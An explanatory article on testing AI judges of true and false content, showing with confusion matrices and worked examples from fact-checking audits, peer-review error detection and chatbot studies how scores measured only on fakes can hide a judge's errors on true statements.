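# Testing AI judges of true and false content: why a high score on fakes can hide errors on true statements

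## What a judge of content does and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI judge is a program that gives an item one of two labels, such as true or false, sound or faulty, or genuine or fake. The item may be a news claim, an exam answer, a photograph or computer code. Many judges are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and others are smaller programs trained for a single task. Researchers also call them classifiers, detectors, graders or verifiers. People use judges where human checking would cost too much or take too long. They test a judge by running it on items whose correct labels they already know.

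A judge can fail by accepting something false or by rejecting something true. A test that contains only fakes measures only the first kind of error, so a judge can score close to 100% on fakes and still reject a large share of the true statements people show it.

### Four everyday uses

Checking public claims is probably the use of AI judges most people have seen. On the social network X, users reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether the post is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests of this kind to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. In the paper's own sample, Grok gave a plain verdict on 19,042 questioned posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Grok makes mistakes, so the real share may differ, but a judge used this way evidently has to assess many true posts.

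Developers also use judges to find hallucinations, which are statements an AI model has invented, in the output of other models. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, whose developers used a purpose-built detector, Patronus Lynx-70B, to mark every answer PASS or FAIL. In software, a hallucination may be a command that does not exist. In *Delulu* (2026), Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues asked judges to accept or reject pieces of code, some correct and some containing a made-up function or library.

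Grading is a similar job, except that the judge has an answer key. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small language models a question, a reference answer and another model's worked solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Judges can also grade much longer work. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check the spreadsheets and slides an AI agent produced for an investment-banking task, and decide whether the work meets each line of a marking scheme. Developers also use such grades as rewards in training, so a judge's errors can affect the next model.

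A judge may also have to decide whether a person or a machine made something. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tests detectors on the abstracts of scientific papers, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) applies them to university applications. Here "false" means AI-written and "true" means human-written, regardless of whether what the text says is accurate.

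In practice, judges often have more than two possible answers, which evaluators must group into two before counting errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, let judges choose among four grades, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and counted the lower two as rejections. The grouping can greatly affect the error rate. The commercial detector GPTZero sorts essays into "AI", "Mixed" and "Human". On essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed, its false alarm rate rose by an order of magnitude when the admissions study both counted "Mixed" as AI and lowered the confidence it required.

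A judge may also give no verdict, and dropping those items can skew the results. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether responses respect human rights, and one model, Fanar, had a safety filter that blocked verdicts disproportionately often on the offending responses. It is better to count missing verdicts separately and report them.

### One judge, 200 items

Suppose a tester runs a judge on 100 true items and 100 false ones. The judge flags 95 of the false items, meaning it labels them false or fake. It also flags 30 of the true ones.

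| | False items | True items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 95 | 30 | 125 |
| Judge accepts | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. Some authors put the truth in the columns, as here, and others put it in the rows, so it pays to check before reading off any number. Four figures come out of it:

- The detection rate is the share of false items that the judge flags: 95 of 100, or 95%. Recall, sensitivity and true-positive rate are other names for it.
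- The false-positive rate is the share of true items that the judge wrongly flags: 30 of 100, or 30%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are false: 95 of 125, or 76%.
- Accuracy is the share of all items that the judge labels correctly: 95 plus 70, out of 200, or 82.5%.

The detection rate and the false-positive rate each stay inside one column. A tester who doubled the number of true items, drawing them from the same source, would expect both rates to stay where they are. (Many detectors produce a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold, in which case moving the threshold changes both rates.)

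Precision runs along a row and so mixes the columns. It depends on prevalence, the share of false items among all the items that the judge sees. Prevalence in the example is 50%. Now let the same judge work through 1,000 items of which only 100 are false. It catches 95 of those, and it also flags 30% of the 900 true items, which makes 270 false alarms. Precision falls to 95 out of 365, or 26%, although nothing about the judge has changed. With prevalence p, detection rate D and false-positive rate F, the general formula is:

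precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

*MAM-AI* reports a precision of 0.36 to 0.57 for the detector in the Zanzibar system, across the versions tested. Even in the best version, about 43 of every 100 flags were false alarms, and the developers observed that the detector marked incomplete answers and refusals as failures. Precision alone does not give the false-positive rate, which also depends on how many sound answers the detector passed.

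### Why accuracy moves with the mix

Accuracy looks like a property of the judge, but it is partly a property of the test set. It is an average of two numbers, the accuracy on false items (which is the detection rate) and the accuracy on true items (which is one minus the false-positive rate), with weights that depend on how many of each the tester included:

accuracy = p × D + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

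*Mind your prevalence!* derives the same expression for classifiers in general. In the example it gives 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%. Keeping the judge fixed and changing only the mix produces quite different figures:

| Share of false items in the test | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 76% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 26% |
| 0% | 70% | 0% |

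Medicine has the same problem. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out that the weights are the numbers of sick and healthy people the investigators happened to include, so the accuracy may not hold in a population with a different rate of disease.

A lopsided mix can make a useless judge look passable. In the banking data of Dücker and colleagues, human experts found that the work met 66.3% of the criteria, so a judge that always answered "met" would reach 66.3% accuracy without finding a single fault. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a more awkward case, because the judge in it does some real work. In a set of 1,000 items where 20% break a rule, it catches only a fifth of the violations and never flags an innocent item. Its accuracy is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 100% = 84%, which sounds respectable for a judge that misses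 four violations in five. (Balanced accuracy, the measure in their title, fixes both weights at one half.)

### Sceptical and permissive judges

The judge in the worked example gets 30% of true items wrong but only 5% of false ones, so it seems to flag items as false too readily. A tendency to favour one label regardless of the item is called a labelling bias. A judge that flags too readily is sceptical, and one that accepts too readily is permissive.

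A judge's verdicts don't depend on content if it flags every item or approves every item. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes a baseline detector that flags everything. This detector has a detection rate of 100%, and its precision equals the prevalence of hallucinations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that approves everything and so gives any model a perfect score, however bad its answers.

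Unequal error rates suggest bias but do not prove it. If the false items in a test are easy and the true ones obscure, an unbiased judge could still make more errors on the true ones.

Raw error counts are even weaker evidence. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) measures "leniency" as the proportion of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer. For the example judge, that is 5 errors out of 35, or 14%, which looks strict. With 1,900 false items and 100 true ones, the same judge would wrongly accept about 95 and wrongly reject about 30, so its leniency would be 76%. Because leniency can change this much with the mix of items alone, it is better to compare the two error rates than the counts.

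### The same words for opposite things

The word "positive" causes most of the confusion. In medicine, a positive result means that the test found the disease. From here on, false items are likewise the positive class, a flag is a positive verdict, and a false positive is a true item that the judge wrongly flagged. Dücker and colleagues follow the same convention when they score judges on the unmet criteria. In the study of scientific abstracts, similarly, a false positive is a human text that the detector flags as AI-written.

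Many papers on grading do the reverse and call "correct" the positive class. Their true-positive rate is accuracy on true items, and their false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts. Lee and colleagues use this convention, as do Jain, Ahmed and colleagues in *Beyond Consensus* (2025). In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the programs that hand out rewards in training, a false positive is a reward for an incorrect response. Neither convention is wrong, but a reader who mixes them up will mistake a judge that accepts too much for one that rejects too much. In *VerifierBench* (2026), for instance, a checking program that rejects everything has a true-positive rate of 0% and a true-negative rate of 100%. In the terms used here, its detection rate and false-positive rate are both 100%.

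| Term used here | Where "correct" is the positive class | Names that avoid the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | True-negative rate, specificity | Correct rejection rate |
| False-positive rate | False-negative rate, one minus sensitivity | Incorrect rejection rate, false-reject rate |
| Share of false items missed | False-positive rate | False-accept rate |
| Precision of flags | Negative predictive value | |

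The names in the last column come from Cai and colleagues and from the glossary of *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026). They describe what the judge did, so readers don't need to know which class a paper calls positive.

Lee and colleagues give an example with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, where "correct" is the positive class. Sensitivity is then accuracy on true items, so the false-positive rate is 10%. Specificity is accuracy on false items, so the detection rate is 70%. This judge errs more on false items and looks permissive. A reader who assumed that "incorrect" was the positive class would read a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, and would think the judge was sceptical.

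Precision can't be converted by subtracting it from one. Collot and colleagues note that swapping the classes turns precision into a different quantity, the negative predictive value, and that calculating one from the other requires the full table. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives such a table for an AI grader of answers to legal questions. Out of every 100 answers, the grader and the human raters both accepted 61.2 and both rejected 27.1. The grader rejected another 10.8 that the raters accepted, and accepted 0.9 that the raters rejected.

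With "correct" as the positive class, the grader's precision is 98.6% (61.2 of 62.1) and its false-positive rate is 3.2% (0.9 of 28). With "faulty" as the positive class, its detection rate is 96.8% (27.1 of 28), but its false-positive rate is 15% (10.8 of 72) and its precision is 71.5% (27.1 of 37.9). Humans therefore accepted more than a quarter of the answers the grader rejected. Accuracy is 88.3% either way, so accuracy alone would not have shown how harsh the grader was.

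"Conservative" is also ambiguous, because papers use it for opposite errors. Collot and colleagues use it for the judge that missed four violations in five, meaning it was slow to flag. Qiu, Azimi and Lensky (2026), in *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses*, use it for an AI grader that was slow to approve, with marks averaging 59.95 where human graders averaged 80.53. The confusion probably comes from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. In that theory, a conservative respondent answers "yes" less often than the evidence warrants. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the term this way for language models deciding whether to act. A conservative judge therefore lets too much through if "yes" means "this is fake", but rejects too much if "yes" means "this is correct".

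"Lenient" and "strict" consistently indicate the direction of a judge's errors. *OSReward* (2026) calls a judge lenient if it accepts too many failures and strict if it rejects too many successes. But papers measure leniency in different ways. The glossary of *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* defines it as the average number of checklist points by which the judge's total exceeds the correct one, so a leniency of 0.5 there means the judge gives half a point too many on average, not that half of its errors are lenient.

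## Reading a score that was measured on fakes alone

When every item in a test is false, half of the confusion matrix is empty. The false-positive rate drops out of the accuracy formula, so accuracy equals the detection rate, D, and a judge that flags every item as false scores 100%.

Precision and F1 don't reveal errors on true statements either when the test set contains only fakes. Precision is 100% for any judge that flags at least one item, because the set contains nothing it could flag wrongly. F1, which combines precision with the detection rate D, becomes 2D / (1 + D). This makes the judge look even better, since a detection rate of 95% gives an F1 of 97.4%.

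The judge in the worked example flagged 95% of false items and 30% of true ones. A program that flagged 95% of all items at random would do about as well on fakes, and nobody could tell the two apart without testing them on some true items. A high score on fakes alone is therefore no evidence that a judge can tell fakes from true items. A low score is more informative, because a judge that flags only 40% of fakes misses the other 60%, however well it treats true items.

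Scores measured only on fakes can also mislead when used to compare judges. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reviews of scientific papers and asked language models which reviews contained one. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, flagged 92% of the altered reviews, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B flagged 22%. But about half of the reviews in the set had no planted error, and over the whole set the two models were 56% and 57% accurate, slightly better than guessing. These figures imply that GPT-OSS-120B also flagged about 80% of the unaltered reviews, against about 8% for Llama. The two models were about equally able to tell altered reviews from unaltered ones, and GPT-OSS-120B scored higher on the altered reviews because it flagged far more reviews of both kinds.

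### Real errors in 1,161 peer reviews

Lin and colleagues also ran a test on errors that reviewers had made themselves. Two experts, who saw no detector's output, compared 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, with the papers under review. They found 20 reviews with a claim that the paper contradicted or did not support. Such errors can be small. In a separate case study by the same team, one reviewer wrote "phi-3" where the paper used the language model Phi-2, and another asked why a threshold was 0.5 when the paper set it at 0.2.

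The researchers then ran several models on all 1,161 reviews. They had fine-tuned (further trained) two of the models on reviews with planted errors. The table shows the models' counts and the precision calculated from those counts.

| Judge | Faulty reviews flagged (of 20) | Sound reviews flagged (of 1,141) | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 33.0% | 5% |
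| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 22.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 337 | 29.5% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 0.3% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 23.1% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 388 | 34.0% | 3% |

The rows are ranked by detection rate on the 20 faulty reviews alone. GPT-OSS-120B and the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B tie for first with 100%, and Claude Opus 4.7 comes fourth with 85%. When the sound reviews are counted too, Claude ranks first, with a Youden's J (detection rate minus false-positive rate) of 85 points, against 78 for the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and 67 for GPT-OSS-120B.

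Precision separates them even more sharply. GPT-OSS-120B raised 396 flags, of which 20 were right. Claude raised 20, of which 17 were right.

Only 20 of the reviews are faulty, so Claude's lower detection rate could easily be bad luck. Claude and the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B disagree on three of them, and if the two were equally good at catching errors, all three disagreements would favor the same model one time in four. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference in false alarms, 3 against 252.

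The experts may have overlooked some errors, which would make a few of those 252 flags right. Another check by the same team suggests that this would not change the result much. Annotators inspected 200 consecutive flags that a fine-tuned detector had raised on a larger collection of NeurIPS reviews, and only 11 (5.5%) were correct. This is close to the 7% in the main test, even though these annotators started from the flags and knew where to look. Some false alarms occurred because a reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

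### When many false alarms are acceptable

Lin and colleagues write in their introduction that their detector "recovers all expert-annotated hallucinations in authentic reviews", which is a score on fakes alone. They report the false-positive rate later and defend it by arguing that real errors are rare, so the detection rate matters most, and the false-positive rate determines how much checking remains. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B cut 1,161 reviews to 272 candidates without losing any of the 20 errors, and a person or a stronger model could make the final decision.

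This is a reasonable use for a judge, because someone who picked 272 reviews at random would expect to find about five of the errors. But somebody has to check all 272 flagged reviews before a flag has any consequences. About 93% of the flags are wrong, so a conference that sent them straight to reviewers would mostly be making false accusations.

The second check also has to be good enough. If Claude Opus 4.7 did it, answering the same question as before, it would presumably miss the same three errors. The two stages together would then catch 17, no more than Claude alone, though the first stage might still save money on computing.

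Choosing the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B over Claude means checking 252 more reviews to find three more errors, or 84 reviews for each. If each check took half an hour, finding each extra error would take 42 hours. That might be worthwhile for a mistake that could get a good paper rejected, but hardly for a wrong version number.

GPT-OSS-120B is a worse screen than the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, however one weighs missed faults against false alarms, because people would check 124 more reviews without finding any more faulty ones. The two models look identical when compared only on the faulty reviews.

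The sound reviews also help to show that the fine-tuning worked. It raised the detection rate of the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 70% to 80% and lowered its false-positive rate from 34% to 23%. The higher detection rate alone could have meant only that the model flagged reviews more readily. As Lin and colleagues point out, a shift in the threshold would not produce both changes.

### Chatbot audits that ask only about false claims

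Several well-known audits of public chatbots have the same one-sided design. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was real, such as "why did this happen?" NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots in mid-July, and NPR reviewed the answers. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

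A chatbot could not have passed this test by saying "false" to everything. To count as a debunk, an answer had to open with an accurate reply or a direct challenge to the premise, analyse the premise or its sources accurately at some point, and reach the correct conclusion. NPR called answers that met only some of these conditions "muddled" and counted them as failures. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, all six chatbots said the premise was wrong.

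But none of the 30 questions started from a true report, such as by asking why Russia had shelled the monastery. A chatbot that also disputed the true report would be just as wrong, but its score would not fall. Suppose half of the claims people ask about are true, roughly the share that Grok gave in Wack and Warren's sample of posts on X. A chatbot that debunks 75% of the false claims would then be right between 37.5% and 87.5% of the time, depending on how many of the true ones it accepts.

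The bottom of that range is unrealistic, because anyone who has used a chatbot knows that it does not deny everything. But if a chatbot disputed only one true news report in five, many users would not notice, and neither would the auditors.

The audit does answer the question in its title by measuring how likely a user who asks about one of these narratives is to get a clear correction. The chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than the first page of web search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google disputed the method, calling the queries "rare" and arguing that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Neither objection concerns the absence of true claims.

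NewsGuard's regular audit is easier to pass by calling every claim false. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, the company picks 10 false claims and writes three prompts for each, one as an innocent user, one as a user who assumes the claim is true, and one as a malicious user who wants help spreading it. Analysts score each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer counts as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation, so a chatbot that did this with every claim would get a perfect score.

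NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes the audit as a test of how chatbots handle "provably false claims", and defends the slanted prompts on the grounds that real users ask slanted questions. This seems fair. But NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) makes a wider claim, that AI tools were getting worse at "distinguishing facts from falsehoods". The evidence was that ten leading tools repeated false information 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Measuring how well the tools distinguish the two would also have required testing them on true statements.

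The trend itself is also less clear than the headline suggests. Over the same year, the share of non-responses fell from 31% to zero. The three outcomes add up to 100%, so the share of debunks must have risen:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

Falsehoods and debunks both became more common because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the answers they gave, the false share worsened from 26% to 35%, much less than a doubling. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) also uses a "fail rate" that adds non-responses to falsehoods. By that measure, the chatbots improved over the year, from 49% to 35%.

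Which measure matters more depends partly on how chatbots answer questions about true events, which the audit did not ask. A chatbot that has been refusing to discuss a true event may help users a great deal once it starts answering. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) observes that answering more prompts and searching the web made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts, but also amplified misinformation. An audit that uses only false claims measures the harm but only part of the benefit.

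### A list of errors with no total

From February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about each claim they were checking, shortly before publishing their own article and again afterwards. In the first five months, they identified 39 major errors in the models' answers.

Full Fact does not say how many questions its reporters asked, so readers cannot calculate any rate from the 39 errors. The number of wrong answers also differs from 39, because some entries in the published list cover several models. One entry, for example, covers four models that accepted an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II space mission.

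In four of the 39 entries, a model denied something true. Two came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated this after the fact-check came out. The other two came from Grok, which denied that the political party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales, and that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York. The charity mostly asked about claims it was about to debunk, so the models had few chances to reject a true statement, and the low count doesn't show that chatbots rarely do so.

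Full Fact concluded that chatbots are not a foolproof way to check claims, and a list of failures is enough to support that. Google replied that the test used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and OpenAI also said this kind of access was not the typical consumer experience. An earlier Full Fact investigation, *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), had a similar design. The charity searched only for screenshots from misleading videos and found that the AI overviews failed for at least ten of the clips.

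Ordinary questions can bring out different errors. Staff at the charity Full Fact scored chatbots' answers to 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested topics such as voter ID, for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its new benchmark. No model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions, but models gave outdated information as current or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. An audit that only checked whether chatbots repeat known falsehoods might have found little wrong.

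The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, an older study on the 2024 UK general election, also mixed the two kinds of question. Its researchers collected 100 questions with verifiable answers from fact-checkers, official bodies and news organisations' election guides. Many were about procedure and other basic matters, where denying a claim would not improve a chatbot's score.

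### Sets that are nearly one-sided

A test with only a few true items has the same problem. Fact-checkers mostly write about claims they doubt, and in one archive of their work 91% of the claims are false. On a test with that mix, a judge that flags everything is 91% accurate, and the judge from the worked example scores 92.8%. A third judge that catches every fake but also flags 60% of true items scores highest, at 94.6%.

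Flagging every true item instead of none would lower accuracy by only nine points here. The false-positive rate would also be hard to estimate, because a sample of 100 claims would contain about nine true ones, and each mistake on those would move the rate by 11 points.

The reverse problem arises when nearly all items are true. In the test on real peer reviews, 98.3% of the reviews were sound, so a judge that flagged nothing would have been 98.3% accurate, higher than every model in the table except Claude Opus 4.7, at 99.5%. The test is still useful because Lin and colleagues give separate counts for each kind of review. The false-positive rates are fairly precise because they are based on 1,141 sound reviews, but the detection rates are less reliable because they are based on only 20 reviews.

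### Signs of a one-sided score

- The correct answer is the same for every item, or nearly every item. A reader can check this by working out what a judge would score if it always gave that answer.
- The headline figure is a share of fakes "caught", "detected" or "debunked", and no false-positive rate or specificity appears near it. It may be in an appendix.
- The test items all come from places that collect falsehoods, such as fact-check archives, lists of hoaxes or sets of planted errors.
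- Accuracy and recall are identical for every judge, or precision is always 100%.
- The authors list errors but do not say how many questions they asked.
- A promised guarantee limits only the share of fakes that slip through.
- The conclusion is about telling true from false, although the judges saw hardly anything true.

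## Recognising a judge that calls true statements false

In tests on both true and false statements, several language models rejected true statements far more often than they accepted false ones.

### ChatGPT and 40 headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (PNAS, December 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 to check 40 real political headlines, 20 true and 20 false. The model is now several generations old, so its verdicts are mainly of historical interest, but the accompanying experiment on readers is still useful.

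| ChatGPT's verdict | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False | 18 | 4 |
| Unsure | 2 | 13 |
| True | 0 | 3 |

ChatGPT scored 90% on the false headlines alone, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. But of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, called four false and answered "unsure" on the other 13. Its false-positive rate is therefore 20% if the "unsure" answers are included in the total and 57% if they aren't. Both figures are rough because there were only 20 true headlines. With a sample that small, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%.

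The "unsure" answers often came with an explanation that the event was possible but the model had no information about it. Prompts that forced a choice between "true" and "false" did not improve overall accuracy.

The researchers then showed the headlines to 2,159 people in the United States. One group was asked whether each headline was accurate, and the other whether they would post it. In each group, some participants saw the headlines alone, some saw ChatGPT's fact-check under every headline, some could click to reveal it, and some saw fact-checks written by people. The main outcome was discernment, which applies Youden's J to readers by subtracting the share of false headlines a person believed from the share of true headlines they believed.

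ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve people's discernment between true and false headlines. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who had to see the fact-checks than among people who saw none, a difference that could easily be chance, and it hardly changed among those who could choose whether to see them. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. Most of that gain came from true headlines, as the share of people who believed them rose by 15.6 points, while belief in false headlines barely moved. The human fact-checks therefore helped mainly by confirming true news. ChatGPT rarely did this, and a test using only fakes would not have measured it.

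The damage was clearest on the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, where belief fell by 12.75 points compared with the group that saw no fact-check. An "unsure" verdict could also mislead, since belief in the two false headlines that received one rose by about 9 points. DeVerna and colleagues had not planned this breakdown, and four headlines and two headlines are very small samples. But readers were randomly assigned to see the fact-checks, so the fall in belief is good evidence that a wrong "false" verdict can turn readers against a true story.

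### Newer judges

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine systems on four sets of claims. One set, AVeriTeC, contains real claims from fact-checking sites, and nearly 60% of the claims in its training portion are labelled "refuted". The systems gave that verdict more often than was correct, including the most accurate one, SANCTUARY, which scored 70.9% and had come second in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC.

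The paper gives an F1 score for each label instead of a false-positive rate. SANCTUARY scored 0.83 for "refuted" and 0.73 for "supported". This gap is weak evidence of a sceptical bias, because a program that guessed at random also scored higher for "refuted" (0.38) than for "supported" (0.25), since refuted claims are more common. A better test is to compare how often a judge gives each verdict with how often that verdict is correct.

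On ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about climate science, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B answered "refutes" for over 85% of the claims, although fewer than 20% carried that label. Even if it had caught every refuted claim, fewer than a quarter of its "refutes" answers could have been right. These answers must come from the run in which the model saw only the claim, because its accuracy was 44% when it also received retrieved passages. It could not have reached 44% while answering "refutes" that often.

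Some tests have found the opposite. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo in which ChatGPT, tested on 12,784 fact-checked statements, was more accurate on true claims than on false ones. Some judges are more likely to accept a false statement than to reject a true one, so a tester can't assume which error a language model will make more often.

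### The 17% figure

An artificial experiment found very low accuracy on true claims. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with a blank answer and can fill in its words in any order. Most language models write from left to right. With evidence supplied, LLaDA-8B was 86% to 89% accurate at deciding whether AVeriTeC claims were supported or refuted.

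Devasier then gave the model a wrong verdict for each claim and had it justify that verdict. He removed the verdict, masked words such as "true", "supported" and "refuted" in the justification, and had the model choose a verdict again. Accuracy was 17.2% on supported claims and 73.4% on refuted ones, so the model called 83% of true claims false but only 73% of false ones, which is worse than guessing.

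In this test, each supported claim came with a text written to fit the verdict "false", and each refuted claim came with one written to fit "true". The model usually accepted the first kind of text and resisted the second. (In 44% of cases, its justification contradicted the wrong verdict and supported the right one.) So the experiment shows that bad arguments against true claims swayed this model more than bad arguments for false ones. It does not estimate how many true claims the model would reject in ordinary use. When the model received justifications that people had written for the correct verdict, its accuracy was 97.1%.

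The study does not split the model's ordinary accuracy by label, and the mix of claims makes the overall figures look better than they are. The two rates and the overall accuracy of 57.3% imply that about 71% of the claims were refuted. A judge that always answered "false" would therefore have scored about 71%, slightly more than the 69.7% that a small Llama model scored when it gave its verdict before its reasons.

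### Does web search fix it?

Search gives a judge access to facts it did not learn in training, so it should help with true claims. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. They measured macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the six labels. Search raised GPT-4o's macro F1 by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles worked best and raised GPT-4o's macro F1 to 0.90.

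Those gains are hard to carry over to new claims. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the retrieval system found the right article among its top six results 98% of the time, so the models could often copy the answer. Even without the summaries, the GPT models with search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in about 45% of their answers. A true report published this morning has no such article. DeVerna and colleagues say they did not test breaking news. The scores are also averaged over six labels, so they do not show whether the remaining errors fall mostly on true claims.

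### Testing a statement and its opposite

A judge may make more errors on the true items in a test because they are harder than the false ones. Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, an early description of the bias, dealt with this by turning each of 2,290 yes-or-no questions into two statements, one that the answer was yes and one that it was no. Each question came with a passage containing the facts needed to answer it. Judging either statement requires the same knowledge, so an unbiased judge should make about as many errors on the true statements as on the false ones.

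| Judge | False statements flagged | True statements flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73% | 57% | 16 points |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 78% | 47% | 31 points |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 26% | 56 points |
| GPT-4, after rewriting | 90% | 45% | 45 points |

All three models rejected true statements more often than they accepted false ones, though the gap was much smaller for GPT-4. One question was whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen. ChatGPT judged both "yes" and "no" to be false answers. A tester can tell that one of those judgments is wrong without knowing the correct answer. Counting such double rejections is an easy first check on claims that nobody has labelled yet.

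In the last row, GPT-4 rewrote the passage and the statement before judging them. It then caught more of the false statements, but it was also much more inclined to call statements false and was worse at telling true statements from false ones. A test on false statements alone would have shown an improvement.

### Missing knowledge and missing evidence

The best-supported explanation is that models tend to answer "no" when they don't know the answer. A follow-up study, *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025), sorted questions by whether a model knew the right answer, believed a wrong one or lacked the knowledge. It then asked each question in two forms. One required "yes" or "no", and the other offered two options that meant the same as "yes" and "no", so the model could answer without writing "no".

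Four models answered questions from seven datasets. When they lacked the knowledge to answer, they leaned further towards "no" on yes-or-no questions in 24 of the 28 model and dataset pairs. The lean was weaker when they knew something relevant, even if it was wrong. Adding a passage with the facts also reduced the lean, but asking the models to reason step by step usually increased it, so longer reasoning isn't a reliable way to reduce it. GPT-4o, the largest model tested, leaned more than the much smaller Mistral.

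Allowing the answer "unanswerable" also helped. When the correct answer to a yes-or-no question was yes but GPT-4o lacked the knowledge to answer it, 62% of its wrong "no" answers became "unanswerable", compared with 34% of its correct "yes" answers. But the option can also replace many correct verdicts. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B had the knowledge to answer, 60% of its correct "no" answers became "unanswerable".

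Part of this bias seems to be a preference for the word "no" rather than for negative judgments. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. However, *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards judging a text's sentiment as negative even when the answers were the letters K and L. A tester can separate the two effects by running the same items once with "yes" and "no" and once with neutral labels. If the false-positive rate drops sharply with neutral labels, the wording of the answers was causing the errors.

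Fact-checking systems have a related problem because the evidence they retrieve is often incomplete. Usmanova and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why SANCTUARY returns too many "refuted" verdicts, since partial evidence can seem to contradict a true claim. In one of their examples, a true claim said that a vaccine candidate had cut symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%, but the system retrieved a figure of 70% from a different arm of the trial and labelled the claim "refuted".

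They also ran Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It was 81% accurate from the claim alone, 38% with passages from a simple keyword search and 87% with the correct evidence. The poor evidence sharply lowered accuracy, but the paper does not report how many of the extra errors were true claims called false. On scientific claims, the usual mistake with incomplete evidence was to answer "not enough information". A judge therefore does not always treat missing evidence as disproof, at least when it is allowed to abstain.

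### Training on claims that are mostly false

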